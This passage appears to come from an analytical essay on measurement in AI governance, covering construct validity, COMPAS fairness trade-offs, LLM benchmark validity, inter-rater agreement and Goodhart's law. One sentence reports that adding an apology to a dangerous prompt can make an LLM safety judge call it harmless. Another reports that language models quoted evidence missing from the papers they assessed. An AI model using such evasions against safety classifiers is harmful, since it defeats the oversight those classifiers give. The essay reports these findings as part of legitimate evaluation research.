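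People use the ratings for more than directing attention. Durivage writes in *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN) Scores?* that such scores have traditionally been used to quantify risks. Pickering, in *Risk matrices*, lists further uses of the grids, including justifying a proposal and rating a hazard again to show that a safety measure works. An ordered scale is badly suited to showing that a measure works. In the simple matrix above, cutting the probability of an accident from 45% to 5% leaves the hazard in the same cell, while cutting it from 51% to 49% moves it to a better one.

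## Whether a number captures the concept: fairness and benchmark scores

A reader can tell that multiplying ranks is a mistake without knowing what the ranks stand for. It is harder to tell whether a correctly calculated score measures what its name suggests. Advocates of numbers and advocates of qualitative criteria disagree on this question, and much of their disagreement has been about fairness.

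### Care costs as a stand-in for care needs

Some American healthcare providers give extra help to patients with complex health problems, and use models to pick those who need the most care. Future needs are hard to observe, so many of these models predict the cost of a patient's care instead. Jacobs and Wallach use this example to explain construct validity, which they divide into seven types. They draw on Obermeyer and colleagues' study of one such model. Only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black, and Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs. People with poor access to care have lower costs for the same illness, so the model underestimated their needs.

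| Type of validity | Question | Costs as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Mostly, since seriously ill people usually cost more |
| Content | Does the measure cover what the concept means, and nothing else? | No, because costs also depend on access to care |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same concept? | Agreement with another cost-based model would prove little |
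| Discriminant | Does it pick up something it should not? | Yes, it reflects racial differences in access to care |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that the model did not use? | Poorly, since equal costs did not mean equal health |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what people already know about the concept? | It should show more need in groups with more illness |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Sick Black patients lose places to healthier white patients |

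The types overlap, and Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so the table can't be used to simply pass or fail a measure. A reliability check would have missed the problem, because the same records produce the same prediction every time. Anyone could have objected in advance, without data, that costs are not needs, but showing that the error fell mainly on Black patients required data on patients' health.

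Even an accurate measurement can lack consequential validity. In one of Jacobs and Wallach's examples, a kitchen designer sets the height of a worktop from the owner's measured standing height. If the owner uses a wheelchair, the worktop may be out of reach even though the measurement is accurate.

### Two meanings of a fair risk score

Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness itself as a concept that people try to measure, and one that is essentially contested in Gallie's sense. Their main case is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both statements were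 true, and Chouldechova (2017) explains how in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 people in each of two groups. Half of group A will reoffend, and a fifth of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
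| Share of high-risk labels that are correct | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| Share of reoffenders the classifier misses | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

Northpointe's figure corresponds to the row of correct labels, and ProPublica's to the last row. A person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk label as such a person in group B, although the label is right equally often in both groups. The figures are connected by the identity

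FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV is the positive predictive value, or precision, the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. FNR is the false negative rate, or miss rate, the share of reoffenders not labelled high risk. FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk. The identity follows from these definitions. Reoffenders labelled high risk make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share of the group wrongly labelled high risk, and dividing by 1 − p converts this to a share of non-reoffenders, which is the FPR.

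For group A, the identity gives a false positive rate of (0.5/0.5) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 0.20. For group B, it gives (0.2/0.8) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 0.05. Precision and the miss rate are the same in both groups, so the difference in false positive rates comes entirely from the base rates. A classifier has predictive parity if its precision is the same for both groups, and error rate balance if its false positive rate and miss rate are each the same for both groups. When base rates differ, it cannot have both unless its high-risk label is never wrong. In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed, on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

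A court that wanted equal false positive rates could get them in several ways, all with drawbacks. It could raise the rate in group B to 20% by wrongly labelling 120 more people there. The label would then be correct only half the time in group B, and nobody in group A would be better off. Or it could lower the rate in group A to 5% while keeping precision at 80%. The classifier would then label only 125 people in group A, 100 of them correctly, and miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders.

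Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result about three conditions for scores that express a probability. The scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of people with a score of 30% reoffend, whichever group they belong to. The average score of reoffenders should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of non-reoffenders.

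Call the average score of non-reoffenders x and that of reoffenders y. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p. With the base rates above, this becomes

- 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 for group A
- 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2 for group B

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means that every prediction is certain and correct. If the base rates were the same, the two equations would be identical and other solutions would exist. One is to give everybody the same score, which treats the groups equally but gives a judge no information about any particular defendant. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

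### Choosing which inequality to accept

Someone therefore has to decide which inequality to accept, and cannot derive the answer from the metrics. Kleinberg and colleagues say they are not recommending how to resolve such conflicts. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

The decision depends partly on what happens to the people who receive the label. If a high-risk label adds a year to a prison sentence, non-reoffenders in group A serve an average of 73 extra days and those in group B about 18, which is a strong reason to care about false positives. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets support after release. With the same table of results, a wrong high-risk label would then give someone help they may not have needed, while reoffenders labelled low-risk would miss out on support.

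Jacobs and Wallach see the COMPAS dispute as a debate about values conducted in mathematical terms, which left the defendants little chance to take part. A company can announce that its software "passed a fairness test" without mentioning that it would have failed a different one. Jacobs and Wallach also object that group comparisons of this kind leave out much of what people mean by fairness, such as whether a defendant could challenge the score or whether the system makes up for past injustice. They mention four philosophical accounts of equal opportunity and think such comparisons could express one or two of them at most.

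Other mathematical definitions of fairness also depend on contested concepts. One alternative to comparing groups is to require that a system treat similar people similarly. A designer then needs a measure of similarity, and someone has to decide, for example, whether two defendants with the same record are similar if one grew up in a neighbourhood with far more police.

Someone who favours quantification can reply that the conflict existed before anyone calculated anything. A judge who estimates risk from experience also has a false positive rate for each group, even if nobody has calculated it, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their result applies to human decision-makers too. If told to "be fair to both groups", this judge could believe that she was fair in both Northpointe's sense and ProPublica's, which the mathematics showed to be impossible with unequal base rates and imperfect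 foresight.

This reply seems right about the discovery, and it partly answers the complaint about concealment. A defendant can understand "100 of 500 against 40 of 800" without algebra. Publishing one favourable figure on its own misled people, and a company can mislead just as easily with a favourable adjective. The complaint about missing aspects of fairness is harder to answer, because no comparison of error rates shows whether defendants can appeal.

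The base rates also raise a question of validity, because COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This measure counts false arrests and leaves out crimes for which nobody was arrested. If the police arrest people in group A more readily for the same conduct, the 50% and 20% partly measure policing. The identity still holds for arrests, but the difference between the groups that creates the conflict may be smaller or absent for crime itself, and nobody can tell whether it is from arrest records alone.

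### How European courts judge discrimination

Courts also have to decide whether groups are unequal in a way that matters. According to *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020), courts in the European Union mostly do this without a fixed metric, an approach the paper calls "contextual equality". A rule that looks neutral can be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Judges have described how large the disadvantage must be in phrases such as "considerably more" or "far more" women than men, and have rarely given a percentage.

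European courts have sometimes used figures to decide whether a disparity suggests discrimination. The European Court of Justice presumed discrimination in cases where 80%, 87% and about 88% of the people affected were women, and a legal adviser to the court thought 60% would probably not be enough. These figures don't give programmers a fixed threshold between 60% and 80%, because the court has also said that a smaller disparity can be enough if it has persisted for a long time. The European Court of Human Rights has also accepted smaller disparities where the people affected belong to a minority such as the Roma.

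Which group to count also depends on the case. The European Court of Justice rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the rule applied throughout Germany, while a German court accepted Bavarian figures for a law that covered only civil servants in Bavaria. In other cases the judges needed no figures. They thought it was obvious that a German rule favouring job applicants who had done military service disadvantaged women, because only men had to serve.

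Wachter and colleagues regard this flexibility as intentional and valuable, and conclude that developers cannot and should not automate fairness. If a company writes one metric and one threshold into its software, it takes over decisions that belong to judges. Courts also have reason to be cautious because a "battle of numbers" favours whichever side can afford better statisticians.

But Wachter and colleagues do not think intuition is enough. A woman who reads a job advertisement for men can see that something is wrong, but if an algorithm never shows her the advertisement, she has no reason to complain because she doesn't know it exists. They also warn that flexibility can turn into "runaway subjectivity", which lets developers pick whichever metric makes their system look best. They therefore propose a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as evidence for the judge.

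Suppose women make up 60% of the applicants whom a lender's software rejects and 40% of those it accepts. This is a demographic disparity. The conditional version makes the same comparison separately among applicants who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as income, and averages the results. If the disparity disappears, the lender may have a defence. The proposal standardises this evidence, but the judge must still decide whether income is a legitimate basis for comparison, since women may earn less because of earlier discrimination.

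This division of labour seems sensible, but judges do not necessarily make values more visible than mathematicians do. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) compares the two and finds that both often leave normative assumptions implicit. For example, a court may find that one rule affects "considerably more" women and another does not, without making clear what distinguishes them.

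### What language-model benchmarks measure

Developers and regulators judge language models largely by benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, filtered these by keyword, used a language model to exclude irrelevant ones, and divided the rest among 29 experts.

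| What the experts found | Share |
|---|---|
| The article defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% of articles |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of the definitions |
| The article offers some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% of articles |
| It gives uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% of articles |

The requirement for evidence of validity was easy to meet. For example, it was enough for a benchmark's creators to suggest that their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also somewhat uncertain. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark can be valid even if its creators never argued that it was, but if only about half of them made any argument, users of the other benchmarks have to supply one themselves.

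Bean and colleagues take as an example GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems that people use to test reasoning. Solving them also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a wrong answer doesn't show which ability the model lacked. Models did markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, so a right answer may come from memory. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for performance on school mathematics, but want more clarity when people interpret the results as a measure of logical reasoning.

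A year later, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested convergent and discriminant validity directly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Benchmarks for the same concept should put the models in roughly the same order (convergent validity) and should agree more than benchmarks for different concepts do (discriminant validity).

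Safety benchmarks often failed the first of these tests. Rankings on different benchmarks for the same concept, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, were often nearly unrelated and sometimes negatively correlated. For abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, rankings on benchmarks for different abilities were about as correlated as rankings on benchmarks for the same ability, so these benchmarks may not measure separate abilities.

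Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what their names suggest. In a typical question from BBQ, a test of social bias, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may just be bad at noticing when information is missing. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

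Another benchmark has models predict from age, education, race and gender whether someone earns more than $50,000, and scores them lower if their predictions differ between groups. Models that rank higher on tests of knowledge tend to rank lower on this benchmark. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model may look less fair because it knows more about existing inequality. If so, whether a low score shows bias depends on whether a fair prediction should reflect that inequality, which is a question about values.

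A test's format also affected the rankings. The rankings from a multiple-choice refusal test were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests with free-form answers. In a statistical analysis of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Similarly, the gender and race versions of one bias benchmark agreed with each other more than two different gender bias benchmarks did.

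These results do not prove that the safety benchmarks are bad. Doctors score newborns on five signs, and a baby can do well on one and badly on another without making the total meaningless. Two benchmarks may also rest on different but reasonable ideas of bias. Desai and colleagues had to group the benchmarks by concept themselves because the original descriptions were often vague, and a poor grouping would also weaken the correlations. Whatever the reason for the weak correlations, a developer who reports one bias benchmark cannot assume that another would give the same result.

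The method can also support a benchmark's claims. Tests of over-refusal, which measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, ranked models in nearly the opposite order to tests of refusal. Their designers intended this, since a very cautious model should do well on tests of refusal and badly on tests of over-refusal.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to estimate the abilities behind the scores. Psychologists have long used statistical models to infer a few underlying abilities from many test results. When applied to language models, these methods tend to find one dominant "ability" that mostly reflects model size, because larger models do better at almost everything. In Kearns's statistical model, a language model's size influences its abilities, which in turn influence its scores, with some random error. The resulting ability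 estimates predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than those of an existing method, which condenses benchmark scores into a few abilities but ignores measurement error.

Researchers can also use numbers to study validity, but someone still has to look at the tasks behind an estimated ability and decide whether "reasoning" is the right name for it. For a concept such as harmlessness, researchers cannot settle which definition to use by collecting more data on scores.

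Comparisons with human judgement have a similar limit. Many benchmarks use a language model to grade free answers, and researchers usually defend this by showing that its grades correlate with people's. Chehbouni and colleagues examined how researchers used a popular set of human ratings of summaries. The original raters judged the fluency of five summaries side by side on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies asked models to grade one summary at a time, or to compare two, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and some changed or omitted the definition of fluency. Even when the grades correlate, it is unclear what the people and the models agree about.

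### Categories can be invalid too

A hospital could drop the cost model and ask nurses to classify patients as "high need" if they are already seeing a specialist. This category is qualitative, but it has the same flaw as the cost model, because people with poor access to care are less likely to have a specialist. The hospital could detect the flaw the same way, by checking whether Black and white patients outside the category are equally healthy.

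Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists face. They count classification and qualitative methods as measurement, and apply the types of validity to definitions as well as to the instruments built on them. Their main example is text that demeans a social group. Researchers might define it by a list of patterns, such as comparing the group to animals or a disease, and ask readers to mark each occurrence.

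Disabled people might object that the list omits calling them "inspirational". That would be a fault in the definition, and more careful marking would not correct it. If a programming error left one of the patterns out of the total, the instrument would be faulty, but the definition could still be good. Wallach and colleagues argue that keeping definition and instrument apart lets people without technical training challenge the definition. When researchers don't separate the two, readers have to invent their own definitions. In two widely used stereotype benchmarks, for example, labellers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group could be a stereotype.

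Fairness metrics also depend on categories of this kind, since someone has to sort people into groups before comparing error rates. Jacobs and Wallach point out that race and gender are themselves contested, and that inferring them from other data can itself cause harm. The European Court of Justice faced this problem when a claimant argued that extra identity checks on some car loan applicants discriminated by ethnic origin. Wachter and colleagues report that the court found a person's country of birth insufficient to establish their ethnic group, which in measurement terms means that it is not a valid proxy for ethnicity.

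## Whether qualitative assessors agree, and what words lose against numbers

Suppose a regulator sends two auditors to judge whether people have adequate control over the delivery company's robots, and one says yes and the other no. If both are competent and saw the same evidence, the engineers don't know what to change and the regulator doesn't know whether to grant a licence. Critics of qualitative criteria expect such disagreements to be common, because a word like "adequate" leaves so much to the assessor's judgement, and researchers can measure how common they are.

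### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious measure is the share of cases in which two assessors reach the same verdict. But two assessors who pass nearly everything will mostly agree even if neither looks at the evidence. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the assessors agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same pass rate but assigned passes at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. In the table, two pairs of auditors each assess 100 systems and agree on 80.

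| | Each auditor passes 50 | Each auditor passes 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the system | 40 | 80 |
| Only one passes it | 20 | 20 |
| Both fail it | 40 | 0 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 |
| Kappa | (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60 | (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ −0.11 |

Suppose two auditors assess the same 100 systems and each fails ten, but no system fails both audits. A regulator looking for unsafe systems would learn almost nothing from these results, even though the auditors' 80% agreement sounds reassuring.

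Careful assessors can have a low kappa when a sample contains hardly any bad cases, because they have little opportunity to show that they can recognise one. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* discusses examiners who inspected animals' eyes to decide whether to allow breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of the 53 agreements were approvals. With 27 shared approvals, 26 shared rejections and the same number of disagreements, kappa would have been 0.77. It therefore helps to report agreement on passes and failures separately. In the right-hand column above, when one auditor passes a system, the other also passes it 89% of the time, but the two never fail the same system.

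Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two assessors, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and ordered scales. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the cases. Krippendorff regards an alpha of 0.80 as reliable and 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions, though these thresholds are conventions. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no coefficient that corrects for chance. Caban picked the papers to illustrate different failings, so the share in the whole field may be lower.

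### What assessors of AI systems agree about

Few studies so far have measured how well people agree when they assess AI against ethical or legal criteria, and most of those are small. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people each sorted 87 requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act into three categories, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69. They agreed most about which requirements concern documentation and least about which involve risks specific to AI, a judgement that required more knowledge of the field.

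Caban found a similar difference when four raters, Caban and three language models, independently classified the 55 papers. Their alpha was 0.83 on which agreement statistic a paper reported, but between 0.37 and 0.54 on questions that required interpretation, such as whether the statistic suited the study. This suggests that people who write qualitative criteria can make them more reliable by splitting them into questions whose answers assessors can look up. For example, they could ask whether the duty roster names someone who may stop the robots, rather than whether that person's control is adequate.

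In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026), five AI ethics experts checked 15 facts that software had extracted from the documentation of two AI systems. They answered "correct" 62 times out of 72, and a majority accepted each fact, yet alpha was −0.03. The few objections were scattered roughly at random, so this is a real case of high agreement with a coefficient near zero.

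The same experts also classified the two systems under the AI Act. All five considered the tool for ranking job applicants high-risk. Three said the same of the tool that predicts body statistics from medical scans, but one considered it prohibited and one couldn't tell. The researchers had chosen this tool because its classification was contestable, so the result doesn't show how common such disagreements are. The disagreement still matters, because a developer may sell a high-risk system after meeting the Act's requirements but may not sell a prohibited one.

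Difficult cases also reduce agreement about harm. People who labelled prompts as harmful or harmless for *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.55 on 225 prompts from a collection that deliberately concentrated on borderline cases. There seem to be no comparable figures for whole safety arguments. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes reviewing such arguments as requiring considerable expertise, but experts may still disagree.

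### How people read "likely"

Even when assessors agree, the person who acts on their verdict may misunderstand it. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. Their written report gave it "a fair chance of success", and President Kennedy thought this meant the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) open *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* with this story.

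Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested such misunderstandings in an experiment with 924 people. Participants read sentences from US intelligence reports and gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the authors had in mind. The researchers compared these ranges with the official range for each phrase. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5–20%. If a participant answered 1–15%, the two ranges would share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

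| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|
| Words only | 32% |
| Words with a link to a table of definitions | 39% |
| Words with a pop-up definition | 40% |
| Words followed by the range in brackets | 66% |

Only about half the people who could open the table or the pop-up did so. An organisation that defines its terms in an appendix therefore can't assume readers will use the definitions.

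Even trained professionals can interpret the same probability word differently. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked 19 of Scotland's 24 avalanche forecasters how many of 100 slopes would avalanche if triggering was "likely", a word used in the official danger scale. Their answers ranged from 8 to 64, and ten of them said 50 or fewer. Two safety assessors could both write "likely" while one means 10% and the other 60%, and their kappa would count this as agreement.

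Individuals can differ widely even when the averages are stable. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a synthesis of 20 earlier studies found that populations broadly agree on what most of 52 expressions mean, though "possible" is a notable exception. But an average may be far from the official meaning. Across the health studies pooled in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, people took "rare" to mean about 10%, whereas a "rare" side effect in a European medicine leaflet affects fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

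Numerical answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the avalanche survey, members of the public gave lower figures when asked for a number of slopes out of 100 than when asked for a percentage chance.

### What forecasts lose when rounded

Friedman and colleagues asked how much accuracy forecasts would lose if people gave them in words whose ranges everyone understood. They used 888,328 forecasts, given as percentages by 1,832 volunteers from 2011 to 2015, on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. They measured the errors with the Brier score, which here is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). They then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its verbal category and calculated the error again. With three equal categories, for example, 70% and 97% both become 83.3%.

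| Forecasters | Seven official terms | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| "Superforecasters", the top 2% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The percentages are average increases in error. They are very large for superforecasters partly because their original errors were so small. If someone forecasts 97% and the event happens, the error is 0.03² = 0.0009. With two categories, the forecast becomes 75% and the error becomes 0.25² = 0.0625, almost 70 times as large. The median increase for superforecasters was 142% with two categories and 1.7% with the seven official terms.

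These results are strong evidence against dividing forecasts into "high", "medium" and "low", but only weak evidence against using seven well-defined terms. On the average question, the loss was statistically undetectable with about six categories. However, nobody in the study forecast in words. The calculation assumes that readers take each word to mean the midpoint of its official range, and Wintle and colleagues' participants often didn't. The loss in practice is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

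The findings bear on values much less directly. Every question in the tournament had an outcome that people could check, on average 76 days after the forecast, so Friedman and colleagues could tell whether a forecast of 70% was better than one of 60%. No later event will show that human control over a robot deserved 0.7 rather than 0.6, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for such a judgement, and the study is not evidence that the extra digit carries information.

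Many verdicts about values contain a forecast, though, such as "the night shift is unlikely to stop a robot in time" or a developer's statement that a model poses a "low" risk of some accident. An assessor can attach a percentage to each forecast, and other people can check a series of them against events. She can still say in words whether the risk is acceptable, which is a separate judgement.

### Disagreement about values

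Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies by language models to invented messages about mental health problems. After spending 90 minutes together discussing the rating scales and practising, the psychiatrists rated each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential harm. They agreed little, even though they were giving numerical ratings. The ICC for a single psychiatrist was between 0.087 and 0.295, depending on the factor, and researchers usually want at least 0.40.

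They agreed least about "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply conveys the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Another used grades from 3 to 5 and gave 170 replies a 4, including 163 that the first gave a 2. According to interviews, the stricter psychiatrist gave a high grade only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

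Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies, and that averaging the ratings erases them. This is convincing for boundaries, where a reply graded 2 and 4 would average 3, a grade neither psychiatrist would defend. It is less clear for harm, because Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every factor but later interpret high harm scores as more harm. Readers therefore can't tell whether the strictest psychiatrist found the replies the most dangerous or the safest.

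Researchers who take an interpretive approach see disagreement of this kind as a finding. *PluriHarms* (2026) objects to treating it as noise, because an average may then represent only a narrow set of values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) traces disagreement to two other causes as well as differing values. Assessors make mistakes in carrying out the task, such as judging a user's dangerous question instead of the model's answer, and instructions can be unclear about a case. Training can reduce the mistakes, and a more detailed codebook, which tells assessors how to apply a criterion, can settle the unclear cases.

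A codebook can also produce agreement among assessors whose values differ, but only by taking a side. If the psychiatrists' instructions had reserved high grades for replies that say "I am an AI, not a professional", almost anyone could have checked for that sentence without measuring any quantity, but the instructions would have adopted the stricter psychiatrist's view. A hospital may be entitled to do that, but it should recognise that it is setting policy rather than correcting an error.

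Worked precedents leave more room for judgement. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 78 employees of a large company classify AI systems under the AI Act, using a web tool with definitions and example decisions, and found that clear explanations and practical examples helped. In the first round, each of 11 participants classified a system of their own, so their answers couldn't show whether two people would classify the same system alike. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that the EU's rules for classifying medical devices cause less uncertainty because they build on decades of practice, but developers of a new AI system can't wait decades for similar practice to build up.

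Panels can reach agreement faster. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) quotes a developer of a mental health benchmark who held many training sessions with group discussions because even psychiatrists struggled to agree about harm. Discussion may correct misunderstandings, but it also makes people's ratings depend on one another. To check whether a panel's verdict is reliable, a regulator would have to give the same cases to a second panel that had not heard the first one's arguments.

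Averaging independent ratings also raises reliability. The pooled ICC for the psychiatrists was 0.27 for one rater and 0.53 for the average of three. The average of nine similar psychiatrists would reach about 0.77 by the usual formula, which researchers usually call excellent. Two panels of nine would give similar scores even if their members disagreed about what a good reply is. An engineer could use that score as a stable target, but she could not learn from it which view of boundaries she was building into the product.

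### Language models as judges

Because panels are expensive, developers often have a language model score thousands of cases against the written criteria. Chehbouni and colleagues review evidence that such judges can favour an answer because of its length or its position in a list, or because a model from the same family wrote it. Adding an apology to a dangerous prompt can make a safety judge classify it as harmless.

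Caban cites measurements by Gurram in which two human annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.835. GPT-4o-mini, judging alone, reached 0.567 against the human standard, and three models together reached 0.432. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so newer judges may do considerably better. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues used a much newer one, Claude Opus 5.5, to rate 37 requirements that their software had written for the two AI systems. It matched the experts' majority on all 37 for both correctness and completeness, but the majority had approved nearly all of them, so approving everything would have done almost as well.

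Repeated runs of a single model are a poor substitute for a second assessor. When Caban's three language models identified which statistic a paper had reported, each gave the same answer in at least 95% of repeated runs, but 8–10% of the quotations they supplied as evidence did not appear in the papers. Copies of one model also share its biases, so the close agreement among the three copies that scored Nayak and colleagues' imaginary cyber program doesn't show that a different model, or a lawyer, would have scored it similarly.

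Chehbouni and colleagues add that models tend to agree with one another more than people do, even on contested tasks such as detecting hate speech. This makes the models' scores convenient for engineers, but it can hide disagreement among people. If the hospital replaced its three psychiatrists with one model, it would get a single grade for boundaries and might never learn that psychiatrists disagree about what should earn a high grade.

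Assessors can also agree closely and all be wrong in the same way. Some benchmarks test AI customer-service agents on simulated customers, who ask more questions and are more polite than real ones. Caban reports that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Judges who all read the same simulated conversations may agree perfectly on a score that would not hold for real customers. Testing the agent with real customers could reveal the error, but adding more judges won't.

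## How each approach can be gamed or bent

An assessment that is valid and reliable when an auditor first uses it can stop being so once people have something to gain from the result. Critics of quantification say this happens to any figure used as a target. Defenders reply that vague words are even easier to bend, because a company can wait for the result and then decide what the words meant.

### Two laws about targets

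*Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in a shorter form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular.

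At about the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that a target can also damage the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Under pressure to raise it, some departments put off recording a complaint until they had solved the case, which distorted the statistic. Burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed, which raised the clearance rate but made the justice system worse.

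### A target for overriding software

Suppose a benefits office uses software to decide 1,000 applications a week, and 50 of the decisions are wrong. Staff can override any decision. A regulator notices that attentive staff override about 5% of decisions, while staff who sign off without checking override almost none, so it requires every office to override at least 5% of decisions.

| What the staff do | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors remaining |
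|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign off everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Check carefully | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Override at random | 50 | 2.5 on average | 47.5 on average | 95 on average |

Staff who override at random meet the target but leave almost twice as many errors as staff who never override. Douer and Meyer's responsibility ratio would not distinguish them from careful staff who reverse approvals and refusals at the same rates.

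*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. The simplest is noise. A small office that decides 20 cases a week and normally overrides 1% of them will reach 5% in about 18% of weeks, because a single override is enough. If the regulator praises the offices that met the target last week, it will praise some for luck. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest problem to overcome, since anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount high scores to match. The regulator could judge offices over a whole year instead.

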